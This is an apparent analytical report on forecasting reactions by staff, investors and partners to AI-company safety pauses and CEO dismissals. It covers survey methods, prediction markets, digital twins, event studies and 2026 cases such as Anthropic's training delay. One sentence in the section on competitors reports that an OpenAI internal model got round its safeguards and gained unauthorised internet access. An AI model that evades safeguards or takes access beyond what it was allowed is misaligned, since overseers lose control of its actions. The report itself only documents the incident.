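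Employees may also hide their views from a survey they don't trust. A *list experiment* protects them by never recording anyone's answer to the sensitive question. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements such as "I cycle to work" and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I would look for another job if the company paused training". If the averages are 1.80 and 2.05, about 25% of staff would look for another job.

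This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 385 people in each half, and counts with a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is roughly 14 points, so the true figure could easily be 11% or 39%. Dishonest answers to a direct question usually cause a smaller error than that. Across the list experiments political scientists had run by 2020, direct questions were typically off by less than 10 points. Economists who tried the method on Hong Kong students in 2016 found no clear difference between list and direct answers for three political opinions, including support for independence. But 22% admitted supporting violence when asked directly, and the list experiment put the figure 17 points higher. A company of 770 people should probably use an ordinary anonymous survey unless it has reason to think staff are badly frightened. A list experiment also doesn't hide the plan,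 since half of the staff read the statement about a pause.

Another way to protect respondents is to add random answers. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone (2,245 workers, according to their VoxDev article). For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a supervisor who saw the data couldn't tell who had really complained. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to about 6%, and reports of threats from 9.9% to about 14%. It is easy to work out how many people really answered "yes". If the software marks 20% of answers as "yes" whatever people say, and 36% come out as "yes", the true figure is (36 − 20) ÷ 80, or 20%. The effect would probably be smaller in a board's survey about a pause, because saying you dislike a pause is much less risky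 than accusing a supervisor.

By sounding people out in confidence, a board can learn what particular individuals will do, which an anonymous survey can't reveal. But the risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people approached. If each has a 5% chance of talking, the chance of a leak is about 10% with two people and about 40% with ten. It makes sense to start with whoever the plan depends on, such as Murati in OpenAI's case.

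Officials who float a *trial balloon* leak a plan on purpose, watch the reaction, and deny the plan if the reaction is bad. They see what people do, including whether anyone organises, as well as what people say. But they give opponents a head start, and the loudest early critics may not represent anyone else. A regulator with a year to spare can accept these drawbacks, but a board that wants to remove its chief executive can't.

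Public consultation reveals the whole plan, which matters little to most regulators because the law often requires them to consult anyway. It is useful for discovering objections but a poor way to measure how common they are, because respondents are self-selected.

A board can also remove much of the need for secrecy by publishing the conditions for a pause long before they arise. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Managers can then openly ask staff what they would do if the rule applied. People who couldn't accept a pause can decline to join, and investors know about the rule before they invest. Nobody seems to have measured whether this reduces backlash when the pause comes. Staff may accept a rule in the abstract and then argue that the test results don't meet its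 conditions. Such a rule also doesn't help a board that needs to dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty, because the board can't plan that in advance.

### How many people carry out their threats

If 20% of researchers say they would resign over a pause, the best evidence on how many would go comes from surveys later matched with employment records. *Comparing Turnover Intentions and Actual Turnover in the Public Sector Workforce*, by Nguyen, Bettini and colleagues, used data on 102,970 American teachers. Education Week (2022) reported that 34% of those who said they would leave the profession as soon as possible had left a year later. Among teachers who hadn't said so, 7% left. RAND's *Will Teachers Quit?* (2022) gives a similar figure for teachers, about a third, but only a fifth for head teachers.

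A staff survey can overestimate how many people will leave and still miss many of those who do. *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden* (Hamidi, Bohman and colleagues, 2018) followed 472 doctors at Stanford for two years. At the start, 28% said they intended to leave, but only 13% of the whole group left. Of the 59 leavers who had answered the question, 26 had said they would stay.

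The evidence on protest is more mixed. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, describes research on the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles in the 1980s. In one study, 74% of the people surveyed opposed the missiles and 4% went to a large demonstration against them. Another study followed people who intended to sign a petition. Over several months, 18% changed their minds, and 15% of those who still intended to sign never did, so about 70% of the original group signed.

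| People | What they intended | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch campaign supporters | Sign a petition | About 70% |
| American teachers | Leave teaching as soon as possible | 34% within a year |
| Stanford doctors | Leave within two years | 25% |
| Hong Kong students | March on 1 July 2016 | At most 18% |

The Hong Kong figure comes from the same students who took part in the list experiment. About 17% planned to march or thought they probably would, and 3% went. On the morning of the march, its expected leader pulled out because of threats to his safety, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers had also told some students how many others planned to go. Students who learned that the number was higher than they had guessed became less likely to march. This is the opposite of what a threshold model predicts, so a company can't be sure whether publishing its survey results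 will make people more or less likely to act.

The teachers' figures allow a rough estimate of how many staff will leave, based on how many say they will. If a share *s* say they will leave, the expected share who go is 0.34*s* + 0.07(1 − *s*). This is about 12% when 20% say they will leave, and about 8% at an ordinary level of 5%. A 15-point rise in the share who say they will leave would therefore mean about four extra departures per hundred staff.

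A board shouldn't apply that formula mechanically. Wong and Cheng (2020), in *The Turnover Intention–Behaviour Link*, combined 152 samples covering 216,093 employees and found that the link between intending to leave and leaving varied between countries and was stronger in more individualistic ones. Citing earlier research, they give one reason people don't follow through, which is that people lose nothing by stating an intention but reconsider what they would lose when they are about to resign. In a study of teachers in 35 Michigan districts, Harbatkin, Nguyen and Strunk found that intentions predicted departures better over two or three years than over one. A three-month pause might end before most of the people who threatened to leave had found another job.

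All of these teachers and doctors also had to find their own next job. If a rival offers to hire everyone, as Microsoft did, the share who carry out their threats could be far higher than a third. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the board should forecast signatures and departures separately.

### Betting on the outcome

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 30%. An employee who thinks the true chance is 50% can buy it and expect to make 20 cents, so people with better information have a reason to trade, and their trades move the price.

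In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and a third company ran for their own staff. Their 2013 draft identifies the third as Koch Industries. The markets beat the companies' expert forecasters, reducing mean squared error by as much as 25%, even though they had few traders, small rewards and participants who might want to influence the result. A 25% reduction would, for example, lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.15.

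Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic. The bias was strongest among new employees, and it was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising. People who sat within a few feet of one another also made similar trades, so fifty traders from one floor may provide much less information than fifty independent traders.

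These companies used markets for questions such as sales and launch dates, which staff can discuss without alarming anyone. A market on whether researchers would revolt against a pause would reveal the pause to every trader. A high price could also encourage a protest, as a public signature count does. Traders who oppose the pause might buy the contract to push the price up, accepting any losses as part of their campaign against it.

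### Pricing a dismissal

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (1996), proposed a way to inform a decision that boards find hard to discuss, whether to replace the chief executive. Each company's shares would also trade in a second market, where every trade is cancelled unless the chief executive steps down within a year. Someone who agrees to pay $120 for a share in that market pays only if the chief executive leaves, so the price estimates what a share would be worth under someone else. If ordinary shares cost $100, the gap would suggest to the board that traders expect the company to be worth more under a new chief executive.

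In *If I Had A Million*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he described a version with two markets for every Fortune 500 company, one conditional on the chief executive leaving by the end of the quarter and the other conditional on the chief executive staying. He thought a million dollars would pay for it. Although he didn't propose it for this reason, covering every company also helps with secrecy, because the existence of a market doesn't reveal which boards are considering a dismissal.

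But a conditional price can badly mislead a board even if the traders are honest and well informed. Boards mostly dismiss chief executives when things are already going wrong. Suppose that a company has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of being in hidden trouble, and that only the directors know which. In this invented case, dismissing the chief executive would raise the share price either way:

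| State of the company | Price if kept | Price if dismissed | Chance that the board dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (80%) | $100 | $105 | 5% |
| In trouble (20%) | $40 | $60 | 70% |

The board dismisses a healthy company's chief executive 4% of the time (0.8 × 0.05) and a troubled company's 14% of the time (0.2 × 0.7). Given a dismissal, the expected price is

(0.04 × 105 + 0.14 × 60) ÷ 0.18 = $70.

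The same calculation for keeping the chief executive gives about $96. Traders would therefore price the shares $26 lower if the chief executive were dismissed, even though the dismissal itself would add $5 or $20 to their value. The price is lower because traders correctly infer that a dismissal would be a sign of trouble. A director who mistakes the gap for the effect of the dismissal will keep a chief executive who should be dismissed.

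Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list this "decision selection bias" among the potential problems, along with thin trading and incentives to distort the price. The bias also affects forecasts about pauses. AI companies are most likely to pause after something alarming happens, and an alarming event can also make researchers resign. A market could then show a high chance of resignations given a pause, even if the pause itself would make people more likely to stay.

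*Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists four conditions under which a conditional forecast can safely be treated as a causal one: the decision-maker fully controls the decision, shares the relevant background with the forecaster, decides soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A board considering a pause can meet the first three but not the fourth, because it wants to know how likely the pause is to be reversed. It can reduce this problem by defining the alternatives narrowly, for example as a pause ordered at Thursday's meeting and no pause before the end of the quarter.

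### Simulated employees

A forecaster can use a language model to simulate how staff would answer questions, without any of them knowing. The forecaster gives the model a *persona*, a description of a person, and tells it to answer as that person would. The persona can be a few demographic details, such as age, income and politics, or it can include a long interview or the person's answers to earlier surveys. Researchers call a persona built from one real person's data a *digital twin*. They test it by asking the twin and the person the same new questions and comparing the answers.

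Two studies from 2024 made simulated respondents look promising. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated versions of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews and reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. That figure is the share of people's answers the simulations matched (about 69%) divided by the share people themselves repeated two weeks later (about 81%). Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. But these were average effects on large groups, and predicting them doesn't require knowing how any one person will answer.

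Later tests on individuals have been much less encouraging. Peng and colleagues, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), gave models people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and compared these "digital twins" with the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation was about 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Generic personas did only marginally worse. Peng and colleagues note that the data behind Park's 85% aren't public, so other researchers can't easily find out why the results differ.

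Research from 2026 mostly suggests that models are poor at simulating individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas fail to make models match individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites evidence from the European Social Survey that models answer with assumptions about a whole country instead of individual attitudes. In tests reported in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), models filled in personality questionnaires using either text a person had written or the person's true personality scores. Many of the models stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only a partial one. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

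A twin can look accurate even when its answers carry almost no information about the person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) uses three measures: how close the answers are, whether the twins rank people in the right order, and whether their answers are as spread out as real ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 employees rate their willingness to resign at 2 on a seven-point scale and the other ten rate it at 7. A model gives half of the twins in each group a 2 and the other half a 3. Both averages are 2.5, and the twins miss by only 0.9 points on average. If a six-point miss counts as 0% accuracy and an exact match as 100%, the twins score 85%. But the correlation between the twins' answers and the employees' is zero, and the twins' answers are only a third as spread out. A board relying on the twins would correctly conclude that the average employee has little willingness to resign, but would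 overlook all ten people who are ready to leave.

Of the five distortions that Peng and colleagues document, too little variation is probably the worst for predicting a revolt. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. If thresholds in a crowd of 100 average 25 with a standard deviation of 15, nearly everybody ends up joining. A simulation that has the right average but a standard deviation of only 10 predicts about one rioter. Digital twins that vary too little could therefore predict calm at a company that is about to lose its whole research team.

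The other distortions are stereotyping, political bias, answers that are more rational than people's, and uneven performance across groups. The twins did better for educated and well-paid people, so they might also do better for AI researchers. But developers train their models to discuss AI safety in particular ways, so a simulated researcher's opinion of a pause may partly reflect the developer's views.

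None of these tests covered backlash inside a particular organisation. To test that, someone would have to build twins of a company's staff, ask them how they would react to a decision, and compare the answers with what the staff then did. A company could try this on a past decision, such as an order to return to the office, using only data from before the announcement. It couldn't use the events at OpenAI in November 2023, because current models were trained on text that describes the outcome. An AI company should also check who can read the logs of queries to its models, since the researchers it is simulating may have access.

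### Asking an AI system for the forecast itself

Instead of simulating employees, a board can ask a model for the probability that more than 10% of staff will sign a protest. AI forecasters at least have a record on questions of this form. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more accurate than a forecast that gave every question the overall frequency of "yes" answers. But a model would have very little reporting to draw on about how one company's researchers feel about a pause, whereas journalists write a great deal about courts, markets and regulators. The board would have to supply that information, and its guesses about staff may be wrong.

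Forecasts that compare two decisions are harder to check. FutureSearch asked its AI forecaster what eight large companies would earn per share by 2029 if their boards kept the chief executive, and what they would earn if the boards replaced them. Each run took about 20 minutes and cost about $30. The median forecast was lower with a replacement in every case, though the gap was small compared with the uncertainty. When FutureSearch repeated the exercise, seven of the eight gaps were within 30 cents of the first result. FutureSearch, which sells these forecasts, finds this encouraging. Consistency is necessary, but a consistent forecaster can still repeat the same error, and the actual earnings won't be known until 2029.

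FutureSearch's conditional forecasts can already be checked against the ordinary forecasts it also asked for, which didn't mention a decision. Since each board must either keep its chief executive or decide on a replacement, the ordinary median should fall between the two conditional ones, but for five of the eight companies it didn't. The ordinary forecast for the software company Intuit was $26.80 a share, above both the $24.83 forecast if the board kept the chief executive and the $23.00 forecast if it didn't. FutureSearch correctly regards such differences as small compared with the overall uncertainty, but Intuit's discrepancy of $1.97 is larger than the $1.83 effect that its board would want to measure.

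The wording of the question also changed the results. In an earlier exercise, FutureSearch named a willing successor for each company, and several replacements appeared to add value. None appeared to do so when the board had to dismiss the incumbent before looking for a successor. For Tesla, replacing Musk hardly changed the earnings forecast but cut the median share price forecast from $430 to $320. Likewise, a board may get a very different answer if it asks about "a pause" than if it asks about a three-month pause that would be announced with the test results and that the head of research has agreed to defend.

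## Investors, commercial partners and Anthropic's 2026 training delay

Investors can sell shares in a listed company within seconds of hearing about a decision, so a board sees their reaction before almost anyone else's. But share prices move every day for many reasons, so economists use an *event study* to try to isolate the effect of one piece of news. An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond what the wider market explains.

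### Measuring the reaction

The basic formula is

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return).

A return here is the percentage change in price over a day. Beta is how far the shares usually move when the market moves by 1%, and alpha is how far they usually move on a day when the market doesn't. Researchers usually estimate both from the 100 to 250 trading days before the news. Suppose a company has an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.2, and its shares fall 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. The expected return is 0.05% − (1.2 × 2%) = −2.35%, so the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the expected one, is −2.65%.

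The next step is to compare that figure with the shares' usual daily movements. If abnormal returns on quiet days have a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of 2.65% would occur by chance on fewer than one day in a hundred, but if the standard deviation is 3%, a fall of that size would be unremarkable.

Most published studies average over many companies, which removes much of this noise but can mislead a board that has only one company. Suppose 100 companies announce similar news, and their abnormal returns average −1% with a standard deviation of 3%. The margin of error on the average is only about 0.6 points, so the researchers can be confident that such news lowers share prices on average. Yet shares would rise at more than a third of the companies and fall by 7% or more at a few.

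### Dismissals and recalls

Studies disagree about how share prices react, on average, when a chief executive leaves. *Stock Prices and Top Management Changes* (Warner, Watts and Wruck, 1988) detected no average reaction when American companies announced a change in top management. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2004) found that shares rose on average. In Britain, *Shareholder Wealth Effects of CEO Departures* (Dedman and Lin, 2002) found that they fell, especially when the chief executive was dismissed or left for another job.

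Investors may take a dismissal as a sign of hidden trouble, as in the conditional-market example, but they may also welcome a new leader. Whether shares rise or fall depends on whether the sign of trouble or the change of leader surprises investors more.

Findings on the spread of outcomes are more consistent. *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility* (Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg, 2005) examined 872 changes of chief executive between 1979 and 1995. Share prices became more volatile afterwards, and more so after forced departures than voluntary ones. A board planning a dismissal should therefore forecast a wide range of outcomes, even if its best guess for the average is zero. Boards mostly dismiss chief executives whose companies are doing badly, so these samples contain few cases like Altman's.

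Product recalls are closer to a safety delay. In 1985 Jarrell and Peltzman reported that recalls of drugs and cars cost shareholders far more than the direct expense of the recall. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car data three years later and found little evidence of significant losses. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied recalls of American consumer products from 1996 to 2007 and found that companies that acted proactively lost more value than companies that waited. They suggest that investors saw a swift recall as a sign that the problem was serious.

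This result is unwelcome for a board that wants to act early, because it suggests that investors may punish a voluntary pause for what they think it reveals, even if they don't object to caution.

### What a share price leaves out

A share price reflects what investors expect the company to be worth, but it doesn't show what any particular person or partner is about to do. Suppose a pause creates a 10% chance that the company will lose its main cloud supplier, and with it its computing power, and that this loss would cut the company's value by 20%. If investors estimate this correctly, the shares will fall by 2%, which the board of a company with a volatile stock couldn't distinguish from ordinary trading.

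The supplier may not have decided yet, or may have decided and told nobody. Prices are also weak evidence about staff, because a company can lose the five researchers who understand its most worrying test results without investors ever knowing who they are.

Many AI companies have no public share price. OpenAI's board had none to watch in November 2023, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when the company announced its delay.

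### Anthropic's announcement

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing American laws on advanced AI and describing what the company would do without waiting for them. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

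The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reported that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait was an experiment in slowing *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better AI models.

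Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Chen and colleagues think that suspicion hurts companies that recall products early. If investors believed Amodei, his statement should have reduced that kind of suspicion.

Investors also had reason to expect something like this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November disclosed that the company had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Both documents were public before people bought the shares on 19 November.

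Such warnings make an event study harder to interpret, because prices react only to the unexpected part of the news. If a delay would cut a company's value by 5%, and investors already think a delay is 60% likely, the announcement lowers the price by only about 2%. A small reaction can mean that investors don't mind a delay or that the price already reflected most of the expected loss.

### A 16% rise

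Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The price then moved like this:

| Date | Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|
| 19 November | Closed just above $97 on the first day of trading |
| 20 November | Fell 8.5% during a wider sell-off of AI shares |
| 23–25 November | Dropped into the $70s, then began to recover |
| 27 November | Rose 11.0% to close at $91.88 |
| 30 November | Opened at $96.63 and closed at $106.45, up 15.9% |
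| 3 December | Reached a new high of at least $123 during the day |
| 4 December | Rose 4.1% while the Nasdaq fell 2.4% |

The figures for the first two days come from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) and *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026). Nolan's figure of roughly 7% is from the first minutes of trading on the 30th, and the gain had more than doubled by the close.

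The wider market also rose, but much less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports gains of 1.45% for the Nasdaq Composite and 0.64% for the S&P 500. Assuming an alpha of zero, Anthropic's abnormal return against the Nasdaq was about 14.4% with a beta of 1 (15.86 − 1.45) and about 13% with a beta of 2, so the market explains little of the rise in either case.

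The beta has to be assumed because the shares had only five daily returns before the announcement, excluding the first day, whose return is measured from the offer price. Two of the five were −8.5% and +11.0%. If the standard deviation on an ordinary day was about 8%, a 14.4% abnormal return is 1.8 standard deviations. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is about 2 with a long history, but about 3.2 with five days of data and two quantities to estimate. By that test, the return on 30 November wasn't clearly different from those on other days.

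### Encryption and other explanations

Even a clearly abnormal return would not show that investors liked the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), an article on a German financial site, reported that the shares were rising amid speculation about a cryptic post by one of the company's security engineers. It appeared at 6:13 a.m. New York time, almost three hours before Axios first reported on Amodei's essay.

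Later that day Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the rise mostly to the encryption story. *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, instead describes investors as rewarding the company for putting safety first.

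The opening price offers a rough way to compare the two explanations. The essay was public before the market opened, and the shares opened $4.75 higher, about a third of the day's $14.57 gain. Some of that third came from speculation that began before the essay. The other two-thirds came during trading hours, as the encryption story developed. This favours Tangermann's explanation, although investors may have needed a few hours to absorb an essay of more than 4,000 words.

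Anthropic's encryption result proved to be a theoretical attack, which Anthropic itself calls "not practical" in its code repository, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026). If the rumour alone had raised the share price, the price should then have lost some of that gain, but it kept rising. Perhaps investors were impressed that an AI model had found any attack at all.

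Investors may also have been buying for unrelated reasons. TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reports that Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, which obliges index-tracking funds to buy its shares. It also reports that the shares had risen for seven trading days in a row by 3 December, so the run began on 24 November, three trading days before the essay. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* reports that on 4 December the shares were down about 5.5% shortly after the market opened but finished the day 4.1% higher. Compared with that swing of almost ten percentage points in one day, the opening gain on 30 November looks fairly ordinary.

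The abnormal return combines everything investors learned about Anthropic that day. If the encryption story added 17% and the delay subtracted 3%, the total would be about 14%. The return is therefore consistent with investors mildly disliking the delay, but much less consistent with a severe reaction, since a 20% loss from the delay would require the other news to have added about 34%.

A board could still score a forecast on this event. If the question was whether the shares would fall at least 10% against the market on the day of the announcement, the answer is no, whatever the cause. The cause matters if another company uses the case to predict how investors will react to its own delay, because an encryption rumour probably won't help that company's shares.

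### Staff and competitors

Neither Nolan nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes any protest by employees who wanted training to go ahead. This is weak evidence that there was none, because both wrote on the day of the announcement. Still, there is reason to expect a mild response, because many AI employees had already called for more restraint that year, some by resigning and others by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually collected 1,386 names.

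Anthropic's staff may also have known about the delay for some time. In the passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company had "recently decided" on the delay, and the original start date was in November. The people preparing the training run must have noticed that it hadn't started. By the time outsiders heard, any internal argument was probably well under way or already over.

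The transfers may be more contentious than the six-week delay. A researcher who joined to build models loses little by waiting until January, but a good deal if the company moves them to security work indefinitely. Some will welcome the change, but others could leave months later, when nobody will connect their departure with the announcement.

Competitors made the delay easier to sustain. OpenAI had postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. A researcher frustrated by Anthropic's delay therefore couldn't assume that OpenAI would be moving at full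 speed, and OpenAI was in a poor position to criticise Anthropic for being cautious.

Customers kept everything they were already using, but the pause in releases meant a longer wait for something better. If they object, it will show in contract renewals over the next few months. Officials were mainly occupied with encryption. On 3 December US agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). That statement doesn't show what they thought of the delay.

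### Complaints that the delay was too short

The loudest criticism came from people who wanted Anthropic to do much more than delay training by six weeks. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tried to work out how much time the company's measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how quickly AI might automate its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

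| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait after every new model | About 2 months later (for a wait of 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

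The pretraining delay has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The waits have a larger effect because they apply again with each new AI model, although researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Since both analyses use the same model, their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation.

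Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", arguing that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks could be half the advantage of a company with a three-month lead while the world gains only a couple of days. Critics and defenders of the delay often cite only the company's sacrifice or only the world's benefit.

They also disagree about whether to pause AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that pausing it altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China, and favors pausing AI research now to gain time to negotiate one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace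 the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports some of the proposed legislation and agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states regulate more strictly, but he considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate".

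One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed to the staff transfers as a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

The critics wanted more delay, so their criticism is not backlash against it and is unlikely to make Anthropic start training early. They could still influence what happens in January by making it more embarrassing to resume on schedule. Opposition from the other side has been mild, but that is weak evidence of how investors or staff would respond to the pause Häggström wants, because a measure that delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days threatens very few people's plans.

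### A delay and a dismissal

Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's dismissal of Altman differ in nearly every way that might affect how people react:

| Feature | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | The chief executive | Directors who had just removed the chief executive |
| Warning | An essay in September | None |
| Reasons given | An essay of more than 4,000 words | A short statement without examples |
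| Length | At least six weeks | Permanent |
| Room to adjust | The company could extend it in January | The board could only hold firm or give way |
| Main competitor or partner | OpenAI had already delayed training | Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff |
| Effect on employees' shares | The price rose | A planned share sale was in danger |

Greenberg's smoking-ban experiment gives some reason to think explanation helps, but seven features differed between the two cases, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The feature in the first row may account for as much of the difference in reaction as all the others. When a chief executive orders a delay, nobody has to choose between the decision and a popular leader, and the person best placed to organise a revolt is defending the measure.

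A board that imposed the same six-week delay on an unwilling chief executive could get a very different reaction that week, even if it published an equally good essay. Anthropic's case therefore deserves a low similarity rating in that board's forecast.

The outcome isn't settled either. Five days after the announcement, the delay was still in place, but Anthropic had only promised to wait until January, and nobody can be sure until then that it won't resume training early. Anthropic can also extend the delay, which makes a harder test likely, because a second postponement would affect people who had planned around the first date.

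### Huang's return to Nvidia

People other than investors and staff can also undo a change of leadership. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company in the interim. Less than two weeks later, on 23 November, the board reinstated him and said, citing input from the US government, that his return posed no risk to national security. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that President Trump claimed credit.

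Huang's resignation was about conduct and national security, so it is at best loosely comparable to a safety-motivated intervention, but its reversal is still instructive. At OpenAI, employees and a commercial partner forced the board to retreat. *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the president personally intervened at Nvidia. Like OpenAI's employees and partner, Trump had no vote on the board. Anyone mapping Nvidia's stakeholders in early November would have listed the government as a regulator of chip exports, but few would have considered whether the president might want a particular chief executive back.

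According to Tangermann, his return failed to reverse a heavy sell-off in AI shares. On 3 December senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's chips reaching China, and the next day the shares fell 7.8%. The Nasdaq fell 2.4%, so the abnormal return was about −5.4% assuming a beta of 1, or −3.0% assuming a beta of 2.

Again, several things happened at once. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links Nvidia's fall to a report that the company would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. Disappointing revenue at OpenAI also hurt chipmakers generally. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices fell by about as much as Nvidia, although neither company's chief executive was facing the Senate. Nvidia had hardly any abnormal return when compared with those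 two companies instead of the whole market. Whether the hearing seems to have cost shareholders anything therefore depends on the benchmark.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic's limits

A partner can also object to safety limits that a company has had all along. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the department set a deadline for the company to agree, and Amodei refused.

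On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who led the department, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued in March. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

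A forecaster who looked only at the contract would have badly underestimated the danger. In February Anthropic put its annualised revenue at about $14 billion, so losing the $200 million contract would have cost it less than 1.5% of a year's revenue, even if the whole sum had been due in one year. But this partner could also try to make other customers leave, and it had a competitor ready to replace Anthropic within hours.

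Anthropic's next funding round is the nearest substitute for a public share price in showing how investors judged the dispute. In May, three months after the break, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its investors evidently thought it could prosper without the Defense Department, or expected the two sides to settle. A board that watched only its investors would have missed the Defense Department's response, which was the most hostile by any partner to an AI company's safety limits that year.

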